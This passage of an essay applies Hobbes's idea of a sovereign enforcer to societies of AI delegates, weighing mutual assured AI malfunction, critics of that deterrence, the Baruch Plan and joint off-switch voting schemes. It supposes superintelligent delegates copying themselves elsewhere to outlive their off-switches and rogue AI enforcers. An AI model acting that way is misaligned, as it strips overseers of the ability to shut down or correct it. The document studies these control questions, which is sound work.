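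Being able to dismiss the enforcer can also make it less patient, because a ruler that expects to lose power soon has less to gain from restraint. In the example where taxing brings 4 a year and seizing brings 10 in the first year and 1 a year after that, suppose the ruler values next year's zinc at 0.95 times this year's but may lose power each year whatever it does. If the chance of losing power is above about 30% a year, seizing everything becomes the better choice. Dismissal should therefore depend on how the enforcer behaves. If a court can remove it only for exceeding its powers, the enforcer has a reason to stay within them.

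Dividing power among several bodies protects people better than relying on a ruler's patience, but if those bodies run on AI, they may not be independent. Kolt points out that only a few companies make the leading models, so agents in different institutions may share the same biases and flaws. If a court, an auditor and a police force all ran on one company's model, a single hidden fault could corrupt all three, and the company might be able to direct them. These institutions should run on different models from different suppliers, and people should be able to overrule them.

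### Building the power without a war

If anyone tried to build an AI strong enough to control every delegate, everyone else would see them as becoming too powerful to resist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states wouldn't wait for a rival to succeed. They would have reason to sabotage the project first, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of a superintelligence, and the AI might destroy everybody if it lost control.

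States could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. The builder could bury its data centre, but construction might take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the leading AI powers. The saboteur's motive is mainly preventive.

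The builder's good intentions might not prevent an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has 50 now. It would have 60 under an honest enforcer, because it could stop paying for its own defence, and nothing under a dishonest one. Attacking would reliably stop the project but use up 10, leaving the state with 40. The state does better by letting the project go ahead only if the enforcer is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. If five such states each had a 90% chance of being convinced, independently of one another, the chance that all five would accept the project would be 59%.

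Now suppose the enforcer is so weak that a dishonest one could reduce the state to 35 at worst, but an honest one would still be worth 60. The state should then accept the enforcer if it is at least 20% likely to be honest. A narrow enforcer is therefore safer to build as well as to live under. This is a strong argument against Hobbes's remedy, even for people who would be happy to have his sovereign once it existed.

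Critics of Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. In 2025, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The two situations differ in an important way, because a nuclear power can wait for an enemy to attack before retaliating, while a saboteur has to act in peacetime and decide for itself when a rival's research has gone too far. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that rivals would find this hard to judge. They can count chips and measure electricity, but a breakthrough in software might change neither, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

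Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff takes work to maintain and don't expect it to last for decades. They want states to agree on which acts of sabotage count as serious escalation, to build data centres far from cities, and to keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. AI inspectors could report whether a site was complying without revealing its secrets. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence was still the best option.

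The critics are probably right that sabotage would be an unreliable way to keep the peace. But the problems they identify also make it more dangerous to build a sovereign, because rivals that can't tell how far a project has got may attack it too early. If the same data centres also run ordinary delegates, an attack could leave millions of people with no delegate to act for them.

In 1946 the United States tried to create a common power over atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed its punishments. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. As in Hobbes's covenants between enemies, each side was asking the other to act first without being sure of getting anything in return, and the plan failed.

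A society of delegates has an advantage over the powers of 1946, because delegates already have superiors. Companies can still switch off most agents, and governments can give orders to companies. If companies agreed to suspend any delegate that attacked another, and governments enforced the agreement, nobody would have to build a new and irresistible power. They would need to do this while the off-switches still worked, and those may not work on superintelligent delegates that can copy themselves elsewhere. Countries would still have to agree on how to respond to an attack across a border.

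Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches for AI projects, and an enforcer over delegates could have them too. If any one of five countries could shut the enforcer down, a country planning an attack could disarm it first. If all five had to agree, one corrupt government could keep a rogue enforcer running. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise. As long as no more than two countries acted in bad faith, the others could stop a rogue enforcer, and the dishonest ones couldn't disable a good one. If each country had an independent 10% chance of acting in bad faith, the chance that three or more did so would be less than 1%. But if all five governments relied on advice from the same AI model, their failures would no longer be independent, and the risk could be close to 10%.
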